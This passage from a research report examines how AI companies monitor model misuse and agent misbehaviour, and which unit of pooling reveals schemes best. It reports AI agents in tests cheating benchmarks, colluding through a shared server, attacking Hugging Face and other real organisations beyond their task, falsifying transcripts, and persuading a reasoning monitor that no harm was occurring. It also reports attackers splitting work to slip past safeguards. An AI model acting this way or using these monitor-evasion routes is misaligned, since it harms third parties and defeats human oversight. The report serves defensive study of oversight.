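*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares whole populations of runs rather than sessions or accounts, neither of which is a natural unit for finding a fault in the model itself. The populations can be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks.

A language model summarizes each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", and software places similar summaries close together on a map. The software then calculates the density of each group's actions in each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A person looks at the places where one group has far more actions than the rest. Behavior that all the groups share cancels out, much as an account's usual activity cancels out when a defender subtracts its past activity.

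This method revealed a flaw in Commit0, a public test in which AI agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a program. The original code was still in the program's stored history, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked there unusually often. After the organizers closed the loophole, this model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 percentage points.

A monitor that judges actions one at a time could easily have missed this. When the researchers showed a language model a similar action from another coding test, it classified the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole.

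The researchers also measured how many actions a person would have to check before finding the first confirmed case of misbehavior. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Test | Comparing groups | Using one group's density only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where agents must cheat to pass some tasks. About 1.1% of the roughly 26,000 actions on those tasks were clear cheating. On the other two tests, the misbehavior was so concentrated on the map that a person could find it quickly without a second group for comparison.

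These figures measure how quickly a person finds a problem, not how often the method raises a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues also point out that misbehavior in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison becomes less useful if every group misbehaves equally often. In the example of the faulty coding model, one action in 1,000 is harmful, about a tenth of the lowest rate mentioned here. The groups in these tests also had similar tasks. Customers of two different models may ask for different things, and those differences would show up on the map too.

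Xu's experiments make a much smaller comparison, between repeated runs of one request. If the leaked value is as plausible as the correct one, a single reply contains no evidence of the leak, and the nine models did no better than chance at detecting it. Repeating the request after changing other customers' data can reveal the leak, because the leaked value changes too. The models averaged 90% accuracy when they had a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, but 50% when they only imagined the second run.

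Accuracy rose with the number of runs, from 88.4% with two to 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. The theoretical values were 87.5%, 99.2% and 100%. This is a rare case in which measured detection closely follows a formula as a monitor pools more evidence, though the formula is not the square-root rule. It depends on the chance that the leaked value happens to be the same in every run, which is one in four with two runs and one in 64 with four.

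Detection also depends on how much of each reply the monitor compares. Comparing just the item the user asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also raised a false alarm on 75.7% of clean replies, because the wording of a reply changes from run to run.

### What the experiments left fixed

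If the matched-filter principle holds for AI agents, the best unit to monitor should be larger for larger schemes. To test this, researchers would have to vary both sizes in the same experiment while keeping the false-alarm rate constant.

None of these studies does so. Isak and Dressman compared sessions to users, but didn't report results for schemes of different sizes. The clustering experiments varied the amount of harmless traffic, and the 2025 benchmark varied the harmful share of a user's requests but kept the monitor's list to 30 entries or fewer. Azarafrooz compared three ways of reading the same logs. Khilar, whose work on model extraction appeared in section 5, varied a campaign's share of the traffic but kept the campaign at 50 accounts.

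The experiments therefore support the prediction that a monitor detects a scheme better when it reviews more of the scheme together, at least up to the level of a user or a cluster of similar requests. They provide much less evidence about how quickly detection declines once the group is larger than the scheme.

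## How large are the schemes that AI companies have caught, and which unit revealed them?

The schemes that AI companies have disclosed range from one person using one account to a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges through thousands of accounts. Companies traced the largest schemes by linking accounts. Smaller ones were discovered in many ways, including through a tip from a competitor and a single blocked request. Models have also attacked real systems during tests. Security alerts exposed two of these episodes, and staff found a third months later by searching old records.

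### Sizes of schemes run by people

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it described three campaigns of distillation, or model extraction (section 5), by rival laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further distillation, along with hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier hacking campaign.

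The table orders cases by number of exchanges, where an exchange is one prompt and its answer. Cases without that count come last, ordered by number of accounts.

| Scheme | Accounts | Volume | Period | What exposed or linked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, distillation | Nearly 5,000, then a second pool | Over 151 million exchanges | May–July 2026 | Account metadata, irregular activity |
| Moonshot, distillation | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million exchanges | May–July 2026 | Account metadata, irregular activity |
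| MiniMax, distillation | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Disclosed February 2026 | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing |
| DeepSeek, distillation | Not given | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 | Account metadata, irregular activity |
| Zhipu, distillation | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Account metadata, irregular activity |
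| Moonshot, earlier distillation | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Disclosed February 2026 | Request metadata that matched staff profiles |
| Fake dating apps | Not given | About 2.36 million messages | Two weeks in April 2026 | Not given |
| Xiaomi, distillation | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Account metadata, irregular activity |
| DeepSeek, earlier distillation | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Disclosed February 2026 | Shared payments, timing, request metadata |
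| Reseller whose customers included a virus researcher | 1 | Tens of thousands of messages | A few days | Proxies shared with banned accounts |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | About 100 batches of stories | Not given | Internal investigation |
| Iranian malware developer | Free accounts in 16 one-person organizations | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Drone swarm software | 9 | Not given | From mid-May 2026 | Internal investigation |
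| Russian state media | 4 | Not given | Not given | Internal detection |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | 1 | Not given | Not given | Internal detection |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Batches of 50 posts | Not given | Tip from OpenAI |
| Espionage campaign | Not given | About 30 targets | Disclosed November 2025 | Internal detection |

The last column gives Anthropic's general detection method for the distillation campaigns of March to July 2026, because the company doesn't say what exposed each one. The three campaigns disclosed in February involved over 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account.

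Even among distillation campaigns, the largest had about 1,000 times as many exchanges as the smallest. By the square-root rule, a unit sized for one would keep only about 3% of the best possible ratio for the other. No single unit therefore suits the whole range, although a very large scheme might be visible even in a unit of the wrong size.

Some disclosures measure size in other ways. Business Today describes two propaganda operations that OpenAI stopped in 2026. One was a cluster of accounts from Russia that ran a fake research center. The other, from Iran, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Neither description gives the number of accounts, and the number of articles is weak evidence of how many actions OpenAI could have pooled.

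### What tied the distillation accounts together

One example prompt that Anthropic says resembles those in the February campaigns asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. An ordinary customer could write this, so a monitor would have no reason to score it as suspicious. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. This repetition revealed the campaign, and a defender can see it only by comparing prompts across accounts. Adding up suspicion scores wouldn't reveal such a campaign.

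Other evidence connected the accounts to one another and to a laboratory. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

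The amount of activity per account was a much less reliable clue. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. The requests also looked genuine because they came from real customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account. A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have flagged many of Alibaba's accounts but few or none of Moonshot's.

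The laboratories usually reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. The scheme's footprint in such a network depends on which rule the defender is enforcing. If the defender is looking for distillation, the unrelated requests dilute the signal. For example, if a quarter of the traffic belongs to the campaign, pooling the whole network halves the signal-to-noise ratio. But Anthropic also forbids unauthorized resale, and all of the network's traffic is part of that scheme, so a defender looking for resale can pool it without dilution.

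One network can also serve several campaigns. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second, some of whose accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking accounts by infrastructure alone would merge the three companies' schemes. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organization instead of banning them one by one, which matters because proxy services replace the accounts they lose.

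### Schemes with one account or a few

Five of the nine propaganda operations in Anthropic's September report used a single Claude account. The same operations were much more spread out on other platforms. The operators who targeted Malaysian voters ran about 1,000 fake accounts on the social network X. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites, and promoted them with more than 250 commenting accounts on X. Anthropic could see a whole operation's work in one account, while X had to connect hundreds of accounts.

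Some operators did spread their work across Claude accounts. The one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to evade detection. The operator's program wrote 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions per batch, and the totals imply at least 100 batches, or three to four per account. In another case, people who worked for an Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure. Anthropic could still connect them by what they did, because their workspaces ran on the same agent platform and followed the same playbook.

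Splitting work over sessions also helped attackers in practice. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers broke their work into tasks that looked innocent. The Iranian malware developer did the same with web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the developer later split the work into smaller sessions. Because each of the 16 organizations had only one user, pooling by organization would have had no advantage over pooling by account.

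One activist, like the thief with an employee's login in section 1, used stolen access. The activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only API keys (the codes that programs use to reach a model) stolen from other customers. The campaign tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic, which both fragmented and diluted the evidence of the campaign. Comparing each customer's activity with its own past could help, since the owner's earlier requests presumably contained no hacking.

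An account can also be the wrong unit for a single person's scheme. The people behind the drone software had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work. If all nine were equally active, pooling them would cut the ratio to a third of what the harmful account gives alone. The reseller in the table had more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one account. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, so the session would have been a better unit than the account.

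Sometimes one action was enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users wrote, so investigators couldn't have pooled past prompts from that traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

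### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In these cases, the models were taking cybersecurity tests. To complete the task, they went outside the tests and attacked organizations that nobody had asked them to attack.

| Incident | Runs that took part | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 700 | Several days in July 2026 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts |
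| UK AI Security Institute | 10 of 122 | 25–28 July 2026 | An alert about outgoing network traffic |
| Anthropic's tests | 7 | About 10–34 hours of work per run | Searches of old records |

The largest incident involved agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared server for software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for a way to cheat their test's automated scorer. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

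OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. On June 27, an alert about network scanning led staff to an earlier group of agents that was using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed and was over by the time another alert, on July 19, led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation.

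Each of the earlier alerts revealed part of the activity, and OpenAI treated each one as a separate problem. Grouping everything that used the package server would have kept the parts together. A monitor judging one agent at a time would have missed the coordination, and pooling by model version would have split the activity across groups, because at least two models took part. The records also weren't fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

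The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then discovered that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. They stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran.

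Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed its incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found attacks on three organizations in six runs. Two of the organizations had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The review missed some runs that had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January.

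Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It judged transcripts individually rather than pooling scores across them, which suits a scheme that is easy to spot within one run.

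Reading more of a run can also mislead a monitor. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this, because the reasoning persuaded it that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. This resembles Azarafrooz's finding that a judge can miss an attack in a full log that it catches in a single session, though here the cause seems to be the model's persuasive reasoning rather than the amount of other material in the log.

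### The model version as a unit

AISI's figures are the clearest evidence that copies of one model share tendencies. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79. If all seven models were equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would account for at least 9 of the 10 cases about once in 3,000 times. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

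Likewise, in four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents, copies of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. They were taking the same test, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. The shared test and the shared model both contributed to the attacks, so a defender has to compare different models on the same task to isolate the model's effect.

Anthropic did this by recreating parts of the incidents. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. About 15 runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Detecting the faulty coding model in section 2 required 100 million actions because its harm was rare and faint.

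No one first discovered any of these incidents by pooling scores over a model version. Comparisons between versions came later and helped explain what had happened. The closest example of discovery by comparison is in section 7, where MiniMax-M2.5 looked up removed code unusually often. OpenAI has also used the model version as a unit for enforcement. By July 29, it had shut down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whether or not a particular copy had taken part.

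Outsiders know little about how much of its own agents' activity each AI company monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two occasions on which independent evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found previously unknown weaknesses. The other occasion, an investigation at OpenAI, lasted six days on site, and the evaluators could neither question the model involved nor access the infrastructure data directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that check whether monitors cover the activity that matters and whether staff follow up on alerts.

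A lack of reported incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what share of its agents a company monitored. It may have monitored most of them and found nothing, or it may have monitored only a few. It also matters how often the monitors raise false alarms or miss attacks, and whether they judge actions, runs or whole groups of agents.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A scheme appears in the table only if someone noticed it and a company chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as ways the company finds misuse. Each is more likely to find some schemes than others. For example, a detector that checks individual accounts finds schemes that stand out within one account, and linking accounts by payment card finds groups that share a card.

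An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 schemes of 25 actions and 100 schemes of 200 actions, all with a δ of 0.5. The defender pools exactly the right actions and uses the threshold of 4.4 from the running example. The small schemes have a ratio of 2.5, so the defender catches about 27 of them. The large schemes have a ratio of 7.1, so the defender catches nearly all 100. Large schemes would then make up almost 80% of the known cases, though they are 9% of all schemes.

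The bias can also work the other way, because a defender who can't link accounts may find many schemes that use one account and few that use hundreds. Five of the nine propaganda operations used one account, but this doesn't show that most operators do. Outside tips depend less on Anthropic's own monitoring. They led to two of the nine cases, both involving a single account, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

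Companies also publish only some of the schemes they catch. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. By comparison, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Detailed case studies tend to leave out small, routine schemes even when the company catches them.

The recorded sizes are also incomplete. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, so the 13 million exchanges partly reflect when Anthropic intervened. A scheme caught early will look smaller than one caught later, even if its operator had planned something larger. The counts also omit actions that the defender failed to link to the scheme.

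Searching a whole population reduces some of this bias because it doesn't depend on an alarm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a search finds only what it is designed to detect. The search of 481 million transcripts filtered out about 98% before Claude read them, because they contained no sign of internet access. It would have missed the faulty coding model from section 1 if that model had stayed offline.
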